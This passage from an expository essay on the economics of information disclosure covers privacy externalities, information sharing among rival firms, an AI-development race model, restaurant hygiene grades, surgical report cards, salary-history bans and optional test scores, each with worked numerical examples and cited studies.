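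The programme also made drivers 30% safer while the insurer monitored them, which helps other people on the road. Rival insurers lost safe customers and some of their profit, according to NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), but the net gain to drivers and insurers was about $13 per driver a year, nearly two thirds of it from safer driving.

Peppet credits Richard Posner with being the first to see that privacy could unravel, though Posner was much less troubled by the loss. In *An Economic Theory of Privacy*, Posner argues that people often conceal facts about themselves to mislead others, and compares them to sellers who misdescribe their goods. In the example, a driver who costs $700 but pays $600 leaves other drivers to cover the difference, and the monitor reduces that subsidy. The argument is weaker for the $600 driver, who refuses the monitor only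 because she dislikes being watched and then pays more than she costs. Posner would still protect private conversations, because people who expect eavesdroppers speak more guardedly and communicate less.

His comparison with the sale of goods also assumes that people use what they learn to make better decisions. *Privacy and Markets* (2025) argues that some ignorance helps markets by keeping attention on price and quality. For example, a customer who learns how a shopkeeper votes may turn down the best offer because of it.

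### When one person's data describe someone else

People can also lose privacy because someone similar to them shares data. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a platform that buys personal data to predict people's traits. Suppose the platform predicts one trait for Maya and one for Tom, and the traits have a correlation of 0.9. Without data, its average squared error is 1 for each. Maya's data, which measure her trait imperfectly, reduce the error to 0.5 for her and to 0.595 for Tom.

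The platform gains 1 for each unit by which its error about Maya or Tom falls. Maya values her privacy at 0.5 per unit and sells her data for 0.25, which exactly covers her loss. Tom values his privacy at 4 per unit and sells nothing, but Maya's data also reduces the platform's error about him by 0.405, so he loses 4 × 0.405 = 1.62. The platform gains 0.655 after paying Maya, so total surplus falls by 0.965. Banning the sale would be better, even though both Maya and the platform are willing to make it.

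The price of data can also fall far below the value people place on their privacy. Suppose Maya and Tom each value privacy at 2 per unit of reduction in the platform's error about them. If Tom shares nothing, Maya will not sell her data for less than 1. But if he has already sold his, hers would reduce the platform's error about her by only another 0.222, so she will accept 0.444. The same is true of Tom, so the platform pays each of them 0.444, while each suffers a privacy loss of 1.254. Total surplus falls by 1.254, even though each responds sensibly to the other. A low price for data is therefore poor evidence that people don't care about privacy.

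This outcome depends on what Maya and Tom expect of each other. At a price of 0.444, both refusing is also an equilibrium. The platform could guarantee that it gets the data by offering one of them 1 and the other 0.444, but that would cost more than the 1.254 it gains from better predictions. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that users settle on the equilibrium the platform prefers. Maya and Tom would both be better off if they could agree to refuse.

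In the model, the damage that identical users can do to each other is also limited. With a correlation of 0.9, sharing is wasteful only if both users value privacy at 1 to about 2.8 per unit. Below that range, the data are worth more to the platform than the privacy is to the users, and above it neither user sells. When users differ, as Maya and Tom did at first, the loss has no upper limit. Acemoglu and colleagues contrast this with a model by Choi, Jeon and Kim, who also find excessive sharing but assume that all consumers are alike.

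Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020) study an intermediary that buys consumers' data and resells the information in a product market. One consumer's data help predict what others will do, so the intermediary can pay consumers less. In their model, consumers gain or lose depending on how firms use the information, for example to set prices, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues assign a value to each person's privacy.

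VoxEU's *Can we have too much data* describes how Cambridge Analytica obtained data from about 270,000 Facebook users who had downloaded a personality app. It could eventually infer detailed information about more than 50 million users. Removing names from the data would not have protected the others, because the data would still have revealed information about people who had not shared theirs. Acemoglu and colleagues propose that an intermediary remove the part of each person's data that predicts other people's traits before passing the rest to the platform. They find that competition between platforms does not solve the problem and can make it worse.

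### Winners and losers when data change prices

Data about one customer can also lower the prices that similar customers pay. Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, gives the example of a retailer that shares a shopper's information with an insurer. The insurer's policy is worth 3 to some people and 1 to others, and costs nothing to supply. The insurer charges a person 3 if it thinks she is more than one-third likely to value the policy at 3, and 1 otherwise.

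The retailer's report affects what the insurer believes about other people with similar tastes. Suppose the insurer initially sees a 31% chance that one such woman values a policy at 3 rather than 1, so it charges her 1. One time in four, the retailer reveals that its shopper has expensive tastes, and the insurer raises its estimate for the woman to 37.5% and her price to 3. Otherwise the estimate falls to 29% and her price stays at 1. Her average gain from insurance drops from 0.625 to 0.4375, while the insurer earns 0.031 more from her on average. Together they lose 0.156, because she sometimes goes without a policy that she values at 1.

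A similar customer whose initial estimate is 35% gains instead. Her initial price is 3, but three times in four the retailer's report lowers the estimate to 33%, just below the threshold, and she pays 1. Her average gain rises from zero to about 0.49. A ban on sharing the data would protect the woman at 31%, but this customer would lose her discount.

Sun therefore proposes giving each customer the right to stop the insurer from using the shopper's data to set that customer's price. If the customer objects, the insurer has to charge what it would have charged without the data. Customers who expect to lose will object and those who expect to gain will agree, which is better than either a ban or unrestricted use. Objecting does not arouse the suspicion that Peppet describes, because in this model customers decide using only facts that the insurer already has. If they knew more about their own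 tastes than the insurer did, the insurer could learn something from an objection. The law would then have to stop insurers from drawing conclusions from it, which may be difficult to enforce.

### Why rival firms share or hide what they know

When two firms exchange information about costs or demand, their customers are the outsiders. Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price equal to 100 minus their combined output. Each firm's unit cost is equally likely to be 13 or 37, and each observes only its own. Before learning their costs, the firms decide whether to share this information, perhaps through a trade association.

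If two competing firms keep their costs secret, a low-cost firm produces 31 units and a high-cost firm 19. If they share them, a low-cost firm produces 37 units against a high-cost rival, which produces 13. Two low-cost firms produce 29 each, and two high-cost firms 21 each. Sharing shifts production to the lower-cost firm, and each firm's average profit rises from 661 to 705. But total output varies less. When both firms have low costs, for instance, they produce 58 units in total instead of 62, so customers benefit less from the low costs. Customers' average gain falls from 1,286 to 1,266.

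The result changes if firms choose prices instead of quantities, or if the information is about demand. The table shows how sharing affects average payoffs in four versions of the example. In the versions with price competition, each firm's sales equal 100 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. In the versions with uncertain demand, the 100 becomes 88 or 112 with equal probability. Costs are known in these versions, but only one firm knows the level of demand.

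| Firms choose | Information shared | Both firms' profit | Customers' gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Costs | +88 | −20 | +68 |
| Quantities | Demand | −4 | +14 | +10 |
| Prices | Costs | −4.2 | −2.7 | −6.9 |
| Prices | Demand | +92 | −106 | −14 |

These patterns match general results for firms that sell competing products. Vives (1984), in *Duopoly Information Equilibrium*, found that firms prefer to hide information about demand when they choose quantities and to share it when they choose prices. Gal-Or (1986), in *Information Transmission*, found the reverse for information about costs.

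When firms compete in quantities, a firm that knows demand is strong conceals this so that its rival will produce less. When they compete in prices, it wants the rival to know, because the rival will then charge more. Customers then face higher prices when they most want the product. A firm has less reason to share information about its costs under price competition, since a rival who learns that those costs are low will cut its own price and take sales when they are most profitable to the firm. *A General Model of Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Raith, 1996) brings most of these cases into a single framework, in which much depends on whether firms benefit when their decisions move together.

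In two of the four cases, firms make the choice that gives lower total surplus. When they compete in quantities, they hide demand information that would be worth sharing, and when they compete in prices, they share it, which leaves customers worse off. A regulator therefore needs to know how firms compete before deciding whether to encourage them to exchange information.

The comparison also assumes that firms choose a disclosure policy before they know the facts. A firm that then found proof of weak demand would want to show it to its rival so that the rival produced less, which could set off unraveling.

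### A market leader that hides its output

A firm's plans can reveal what it knows about demand, even if it cannot prove that information. Matsuno (2024), in *Disclosure, Signaling, and First-Mover (Dis)advantage*, models a market leader that knows more about demand than its rival. The leader can announce how much it will produce, but must then produce that amount. Toyota, for example, regularly publishes the number of vehicles it plans to make.

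If the rival knew the level of demand, the leader would benefit from announcing a large output, because the rival would respond by producing less. But a rival that doesn't know may take a large output as a sign of strong demand and produce more. To avoid this, the leader has to announce less than it would like to produce. When it must always publish its plans, this reduces its profit so much that it earns less than its rival.

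If publication is voluntary, the leader announces its output only when demand is weak, because a rival expecting strong demand would produce too much. When demand is strong, the leader keeps quiet and produces more. The rival infers from silence that demand is probably strong, but this does not lead to full unraveling, because an announcement would force the leader to cut its output. The more similar the two firms' products are, the less often the leader announces its output. A leader that also cares about its share price may do so only when demand is moderate.

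### Races in which everyone bears the risk

Information about rivals can endanger people outside an industry. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model teams that race to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of precautions from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. If the winner's precautions are 0.7, its system has a 70% chance of being safe and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone.

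Suppose two teams each regard a win by the other as no better than a disaster, and both teams' capabilities are public. A team that leads by 0.3 then takes precautions of 0.3. If it took more, the other team could overtake it by taking almost no precautions. At 0.3, the other team could only draw level by taking none, which would make a disaster certain. Close races are therefore the most dangerous, while a team that leads by 1 or more can take full precautions without being overtaken.

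The table gives the probability of disaster in this two-team case, when capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere in the range shown.

| Range of capability | Teams know neither capability | Each team knows only its own | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

When capability ranges from 0 to 2, a team that knows neither capability takes full precautions, because dropping some would raise its chance of winning too little to justify the risk. A team that knows only its own capability sets its precautions at half that value, so a weak winner is dangerous. When both capabilities are public, even two strong teams will cut precautions if their capabilities are close.

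The ranking can change if the teams are less hostile. Suppose each team values a safe win by its rival half as much as its own, and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5. The probability of disaster is 50% if teams know neither capability, 78% if each knows only its own, and 67% if both are public. A team that knows it is behind may prefer to let a careful leader win. Making capabilities public therefore reduces the danger if teams would otherwise know only their own.

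Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later analysed races in which a lead raises a team's chance of winning but does not guarantee it. They found that revealing capabilities may show teams that they are far apart, so they stop taking risks, or that they are close, so they take more. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning.

All these results concern openness about capabilities when teams cannot commit to being careful. Openness about precautions could work differently, because if each team could verify the other's precautions and promise to match them, both could take full precautions. The more capable team would still win, but without the risk of disaster.

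### When others benefit from imitation

Outsiders sometimes gain when a receiver knows less. Lukyanov and Zolotarev (2026), in *Hidden Eligibility and the Credibility of Adoption*, study a government that subsidises early buyers of a new technology. Later buyers learn from early purchases, but they learn less from a purchase if the buyer may have had a subsidy.

Suppose a heating system costs 0.6 and is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0 to every household. Early households have private information that is right 80% of the time. They buy only if that information is favourable, unless they receive a subsidy, in which case they always buy. A neighbour who sees the purchase will copy it if she thinks the system is at least 60% likely to be worth 1. Each copied purchase also brings outsiders a benefit of 0.3, such as cleaner air.

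Out of 100 early households, 60 receive the subsidy and buy. Of the other 40, 20 have good news about the system and buy. If the government says nothing about who had a subsidy, neighbours think the system is only 57.5% likely to work, and none of them copies. If it identifies every subsidised household, neighbours copy only the 20 buyers without a subsidy. If it identifies just 20 of the subsidised households, 60 other buyers remain, 20 without a subsidy and 40 with one. Neighbours who see one of these 60 purchases think the system is exactly 60% likely to work, so they copy all 60.

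| What the government reveals | Copied purchases | Neighbours' gain | Outsiders' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All subsidised households | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 20 of the subsidised households | 60 | 0 | 18 | 18 |

The neighbours would prefer full disclosure because it lets them avoid purchases that are bad for them on average. Partial disclosure leaves them only just willing to act, as with the judge and the prosecutor, but here the benefit to outsiders outweighs what the neighbours give up. This argument for withholding information depends on the government being unable to subsidise later buyers. If it could pay the neighbours directly for the cleaner air, there might be no reason to withhold information from them.

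### Disclosing carbon emissions

Climate disclosure is often a substitute for a tax that governments have not imposed. The hope is that investors will charge polluting firms more for capital, so those firms invest less. In *Climate conscious investors, carbon disclosures, and efficiency*, Agarwal and Suarez (2024) model firms that can pay to prove how much carbon they emit per unit of investment. The cleanest firms disclose, and investors charge all the others for the average emissions of the firms that don't.

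A subsidy for disclosure persuades some of the cleaner silent firms to disclose. Their capital becomes cheaper, so they invest and emit more. The firms that stay silent look dirtier, pay more for capital and emit less, so total emissions can rise or fall. Suppose two silent firms each invest 10, and one emits 1 tonne per unit invested while the other emits 3, for a total of 40 tonnes. The cleaner firm then discloses and raises its investment to 16. Total emissions rise to 43 tonnes if the other firm cuts its investment to 9, but fall to 37 if it cuts to 7. Agarwal and Suarez find examples of both increases and decreases in emissions, and in welfare.

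If a tax or investors' own concerns already make firms bear the full cost of their emissions, firms in the model disclose too much, for the same reason as sellers in Jovanovic's market for products of unknown quality. The best policy in this model therefore combines a carbon tax with a tax on disclosure.

Agarwal and Suarez note that their model omits some of the strongest arguments for disclosure. It assumes that governments and investors can charge silent firms according to an estimate of their emissions, but firms might challenge such a tax in court, and investors might overlook emissions that nobody reports. The model also treats each firm's technology as fixed. In practice, a silent firm that cut its emissions per unit would still pay the same charge as the average silent firm, so it would have little reason to cut them unless it could prove the reduction.

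## What happened when disclosure became compulsory or was restricted

Researchers studying a real market often learn what silent senders were hiding only when a law forces everyone to disclose, whereas an experimenter in a laboratory can see it directly. They can then check whether the new information changed anyone's behaviour. They usually compare the trend in places where the rule changed with the trend elsewhere, and attribute the difference to the rule. This works only if the two trends would otherwise have been the same.

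### Fat in salad dressing

Until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act, American food companies could choose whether to print nutrition facts on most products. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, Mathios (2000) studied salad dressings using labels and supermarket sales data from before and after the law. Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a nutrition label, but most of the fattier ones did not. This only partly fits the theory of unraveling, which predicts that once the best products disclose, the others follow. Mathios found that fat content still varied widely among the unlabelled dressings, and that the fattiest lost significant sales once they had to carry a label.

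The fall in sales doesn't prove that shoppers had been naive about missing labels. Suppose unlabelled dressings contain 10, 14 or 18 grams of fat per serving, all equally common, and shoppers correctly expect 14 on average. When labels become compulsory, the 18-gram dressing loses customers because it is worse than they expected, even though their expectations were right on average. It is harder to explain why the maker of the 10-gram dressing had not already labelled it. Mathios regards labels as a cheap and credible way to disclose, so cost is not an obvious explanation. Shoppers may have assumed that unlabelled products contained less fat than they did. Some may also have liked the taste of fat, in which case not every maker wanted its dressing to look low in fat.

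The study measures how firms and shoppers behaved, but it does not show whether people ate less fat overall, since someone who gives up a rich dressing may eat more cheese. A growing dislike of fatty food over the same years could also have reduced sales, which is the main weakness of a comparison over time.

Total surplus also depends on the cost of the labels. According to Progressive Grocer's *Study: Nutrition Labels Can Hurt Food Industry Competition*, the industry spent between $1.4 billion and $2.3 billion to change about 250,000 labels, or roughly $5,600 to $9,200 each. *The Effect of Standardized Information on Firm Survival and Marketing Strategies* found that large firms had an advantage in responding to the regulation. If smaller firms left the market as a result, shoppers may have gained information about the remaining products but had fewer products to choose from.

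### Grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county began to issue a grade card after every hygiene inspection. Restaurants received an A for a score of at least 90 out of 100, a B for the 80s and a C for the 70s. Each city in the county decided whether restaurants had to display the card, so posting was compulsory in some places and voluntary in others.

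*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) combined inspection results with tax records for 13,544 restaurants. The table shows its estimates of how the cards changed scores and revenue.

| | Posting compulsory | Posting voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Average inspection score | +5.3% | +3.9% |
| Revenue of A restaurants | +5.7% | +3.3% |
| Revenue of B restaurants | +0.7% | not reliably different from A |
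| Revenue of C restaurants | −1% | not reliably different from A |

Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Inspectors had scored kitchens for years, so proof of good hygiene existed, but diners had no standard card that let them recognise and compare it. After the cards were introduced, an A grade was worth nearly $15,000 a year to the average restaurant.

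Scores rose almost as much where posting was voluntary, but Jin and Leslie warn against concluding that unraveling made compulsion unnecessary. Restaurants may have been preparing for a compulsory rule, which most of the slower cities adopted within a year. The revenue figures also suggest that diners in cities with voluntary posting were not very sceptical of restaurants without a card. Jin and Leslie think news coverage may have been responsible, since it emphasised compulsory posting without explaining that many cities had not adopted it. Unraveling requires diners to know that a restaurant without a card has a grade and has chosen not to show it, and the coverage could have led them to misread a missing card.

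The scores might have risen for reasons other than cleaner kitchens. The county changed its scoring criteria twice during the study, though Jin and Leslie estimated those effects separately. Inspectors may also have become more lenient once a low grade could drive customers away. The Transparency Policy Project describes research by Daniel Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

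Maricopa County in Arizona provides a longer-lasting test of voluntary grades. Since 2011, inspectors there have asked the manager at each unannounced inspection whether the restaurant wants a grade. *Incomplete Disclosure* finds that the weaker A restaurants and the stronger B restaurants tend to disclose, while the better A restaurants stay silent. The study's preferred explanation is "countersignalling". A restaurant that diners already trust has little to gain from displaying a grade, and going without one can set it apart from restaurants that need it. Diners therefore cannot assume that restaurants without grades have the worst kitchens.

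Where the information appears also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that after the review site Yelp began to show San Francisco's hygiene scores, intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to those with higher scores. An alert shown only for the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by another 9%, and restaurants that received one were less likely to receive a second alert. These results concern purchase intentions and later inspections, not illness.

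### Whether the grades prevented illness

Jin and Leslie checked whether kitchens had really become cleaner by using hospital records, which a lenient inspector cannot change. They estimated that the grade cards reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%, using the rest of California and other digestive disorders as comparisons. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators cited the 20% figure in 61% of the debates they identified.

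Ho and colleagues reproduced the estimate, but their further analysis did not support the conclusion. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added laboratory-confirmed cases of illness. The longer record showed a large salmonella outbreak in Southern California, mainly from contaminated eggs, which peaked around 1994 and was dying out when Los Angeles introduced its cards. In 1998, reported salmonella cases per person fell by 20% in Los Angeles County and by 40% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

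Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the other Southern California counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had changed its grading rules, yet the estimated reduction in illness was about as large as the one in Los Angeles. They also found that the statistical model was flawed because it used the same trend for foodborne illness and other digestive disorders outside Los Angeles. When they allowed separate trends and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the estimated effect of the grades was close to zero.

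In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defend their comparison with California as a whole. They find a pronounced decline in Los Angeles relative to central and Northern California, but no significant decline relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggest this may be because the Los Angeles rule also improved hygiene in nearby counties, which would make those counties a poor comparison.

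The outbreak seems the better explanation because it accounts for a decline that began years before the grades, and Ho and colleagues found no significant spillovers between counties. Grades may still affect health. A few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions, so, as Ho and colleagues point out, the improved comparisons could miss even a substantial benefit. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. The case for grades therefore rests on how restaurants and diners changed their behaviour, and the gain in receiver welfare that made the policy famous remains unproven.

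### Report cards on heart surgery

Hygiene grades and published death rates gave restaurants a reason to clean their kitchens and surgeons a reason to operate better. But the death rates also gave surgeons a reason to avoid patients who were likely to die. Suppose a hospital operates on 100 healthier patients, of whom one dies, and 20 sicker ones, of whom two die. Its death rate is 2.5%. If it turns away the sicker patients and four of them die without surgery, its published rate falls to 1%, but total deaths rise from three to five.

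New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania published rates for hospitals and surgeons in November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for patients' health. But doctors know more about a patient's condition than a database records, so they could still improve their figures by choosing patients carefully. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said that the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

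In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) found a way to measure the effect on patients whom surgeons turned away. Earlier studies had looked only at people who received surgery, so death rates could fall simply because surgeons rejected sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues also followed all elderly Medicare patients who went to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little control over who arrives. The researchers compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states from 1987 to 1994.

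The table shows the estimated changes in percentage points. Sicker patients are those who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack. The ranges reflect two assumptions about when the New York report cards began to have an effect.

| Within a year of the heart attack | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass surgery | +0.8 to +1.4 | about 0 |
| Angioplasty, a less invasive treatment | no clear change | −1.5 to −1.7 |
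| Return to hospital with heart failure | −0.2 | +2.1 |
| Return to hospital with another heart attack | no clear change | +0.4 |

The increase in heart failure was large, since only about 9% of sicker patients normally returned to hospital with it. Hospital spending on the average heart-attack patient rose by about 4%. The evidence on deaths was weaker, because they rose significantly among sicker patients under only one of the two start dates.

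The report cards did bring one benefit their supporters had hoped for. Teaching hospitals began treating sicker heart-attack patients, on average, which suggests that people with more to gain from skilled treatment became more likely to receive it there. But Dranove and colleagues conclude that, on balance, the report cards reduced both patients' welfare and social welfare, at least in the short run.

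The problem arose even though report cards disclosed accurate numbers. In the basic theory of disclosure, evidence reveals a type that the sender can't change, but here a surgeon could change the evidence without becoming more skilled, by choosing whom to treat.

This study comes closer than the others to measuring total surplus, because it counts both health and hospital spending. Its main weakness is that something else might have changed in New York and Pennsylvania at the same time. When Dranove and colleagues compared these states with only Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, the rise in spending was no longer statistically significant, but the harm to sicker patients remained. The study also ends too soon to measure improvements in surgery that take years to develop.

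### Workers who reveal their pay unasked

Salary-history bans, by contrast, stop employers from asking applicants what they earned in their last job. By May 2025, 22 US states had some form of ban. Supporters hope the bans will prevent past discrimination from influencing future pay. But applicants can still volunteer the information, and those with high salaries may have good reason to. If enough of them do, employers may assume silent applicants were badly paid.

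For *The Gender Disclosure Gap*, Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2024) surveyed American workers in 2019 and 2021 about their recent job searches. They classified 28% as always disclosing their pay, even when nobody asks, 19% as never disclosing it and 52% as disclosing it only if asked. If only 10% of people stayed silent, about 63% would rather reveal an unflattering salary than be among them. Men were more likely than women to volunteer their pay, even among workers with similar salaries.

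Unprompted disclosure rose by six to eight percentage points between the two surveys. This is consistent with the bans gradually unraveling, but the sample included places without bans, and Agan and colleagues do not claim that the bans caused the increase. They also relied on people's accounts of their job searches and did not observe the applications themselves.

A separate experiment shows how employers interpret silence about past pay. In *Salary History and Employer Demand*, Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2025) hired hundreds of recruiters to evaluate more than 2,000 job applications, without telling them the applicants were fictitious. The experiment randomly varied whether the form asked about past pay and whether the applicant disclosed it. Recruiters thought less of silent applicants and believed they had a weaker bargaining position, but penalised silent women less than silent men.

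This difference can be a sensible response to how men and women disclose. Suppose half of men earn $60,000 and half earn $100,000, and the same is true of women. Half of the well-paid men volunteer their salary, but only a fifth of the well-paid women do, and nobody earning $60,000 does. The average salary of the silent men is then about $73,300, compared with $77,800 for the silent women. A recruiter who understands this will lower their salary estimate less for a silent woman than for a silent man.

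A high salary can also count against an applicant. In an earlier version of the paper, Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2021) report that each additional dollar of disclosed pay raised the salary offer by 68 cents. It also raised the most recruiters were willing to pay by 65 cents, but it raised their estimate of competing offers by 77 cents. Applicants who disclosed therefore received higher offers but fewer callbacks, since recruiters expected some of them to be too expensive. Unraveling depends on everyone wanting to look like a higher type, which is only partly true when the same number indicates both skill and price.

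### What the bans did to pay and hiring

Employers without pay histories have to learn about applicants in other ways. In *How Do Employers Use Compensation History?*, Barach and Horton hid past pay from a randomly chosen group of employers. According to Equitable Growth's *Disclosing salary history perpetuates past discrimination*, these employers interviewed and hired people with lower past wages and offered higher starting pay. Random assignment makes the comparison convincing, but the experiment mainly measures employers' initial reactions, and applicants may need years to learn that withholding their pay history looks bad.

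Studies of salary history bans disagree, particularly about their effect on women's pay. Sinha (2022), in *US Salary History Bans*, found that the bans reduced the gender gap in hourly wages by two percentage points, almost entirely because women earned more. CLEAR (2026), the US Labor Department's evidence clearinghouse, rates the causal evidence as "moderate". States with bans already had smaller pay gaps than other states, so they may have been doing more to help women in other ways, although Sinha found similar trends in both groups before the bans.

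A more recent analysis is less favourable. *Salary History Bans, Job Mobility, and Pay Gaps* (Sran, Vetter and Walsh, 2020, revised March 2026) finds that wages rose for both men and women, but the pay gap among new hires did not narrow and the overall gap widened. People changed jobs less often, especially women, and workers were less well matched to the jobs they took.

In *The Effect of Salary History Bans on Labor Market Reattachment*, Tunc (2025) finds that workers who had lost their jobs stayed unemployed about 19% longer after a ban, an increase of just over three weeks. Women accounted for most of the increase, with almost seven extra weeks, and their earnings fell by 14.5%. Tunc suggests that women may have been hurt more because they were less likely to volunteer their past pay. The data do not record who disclosed, so this explanation is untested.

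The studies may disagree partly because they cover different people. Workers who have just lost a job are in a weaker position than those who move by choice, and Tunc gives this as a reason for finding lower pay for women where broader studies often find the opposite. Several states also passed their bans together with other equal pay laws, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of hiding salaries.

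Higher wages alone don't raise total surplus, because employers pay them. Worse matches reduce it, and so does longer unemployment unless people use the extra time to find more suitable work. The decline in match quality that Sran and colleagues report makes it less likely that they do. Serfling and Sun (2026), in *Silencing Salary Talk*, add that the bans made hiring more uncertain and expensive, which discouraged firms from making long-term investments. None of these studies adds up the gains and losses for everyone, but together they suggest that a ban can move money to workers while making it harder to match people with suitable jobs.

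Other laws require employers to state the pay in job advertisements. Money reports that these laws appear to raise wages with few drawbacks, and that more than two thirds of US job postings now include pay. Tunc also notes that earlier studies of these laws found higher wages and no evidence of harm. Unlike a salary-history ban, these laws give applicants information without taking any away from employers, and they don't leave employers to draw conclusions from an applicant's silence.

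### Optional test scores

Colleges that made test scores optional restricted information more mildly, by giving up their right to demand it. Unraveling was incomplete in the data of McManus and colleagues, although scores are verifiable and cheap to send. Colleges probably did not meet two conditions for full unraveling. They had to be sceptical of applicants who sent no score, which many had promised not to be, and they had to know who had a score to send.

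Those data measure applicants' behaviour and colleges' responses. Students who withheld their scores had weaker first-year results, which suggests that the scores contained useful information. The data do not show whether requiring scores would have improved those results or led colleges to admit other students who would have benefited more.

Some colleges, including MIT and Dartmouth, have since reinstated the test requirement. This goes further than requiring applicants to disclose existing results, because those who have never taken the test must now take it or apply elsewhere. The change can therefore affect who applies as well as what colleges know about them. A fair evaluation would need to count the cost of the additional tests and follow the people who were deterred from applying, as well as compare the grades of those who enrolled.

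The decision to reinstate score requirements is also hard to explain with the model of Dessein and colleagues, in which a college never loses by making scores optional if it can choose how to treat a missing score. The model assumes that applicants know what the college will choose. If some applicants withhold scores that would have helped them, perhaps because they compare themselves with the wrong group, the college may reject people it would have wanted. Requiring scores could then benefit both the college and those applicants.
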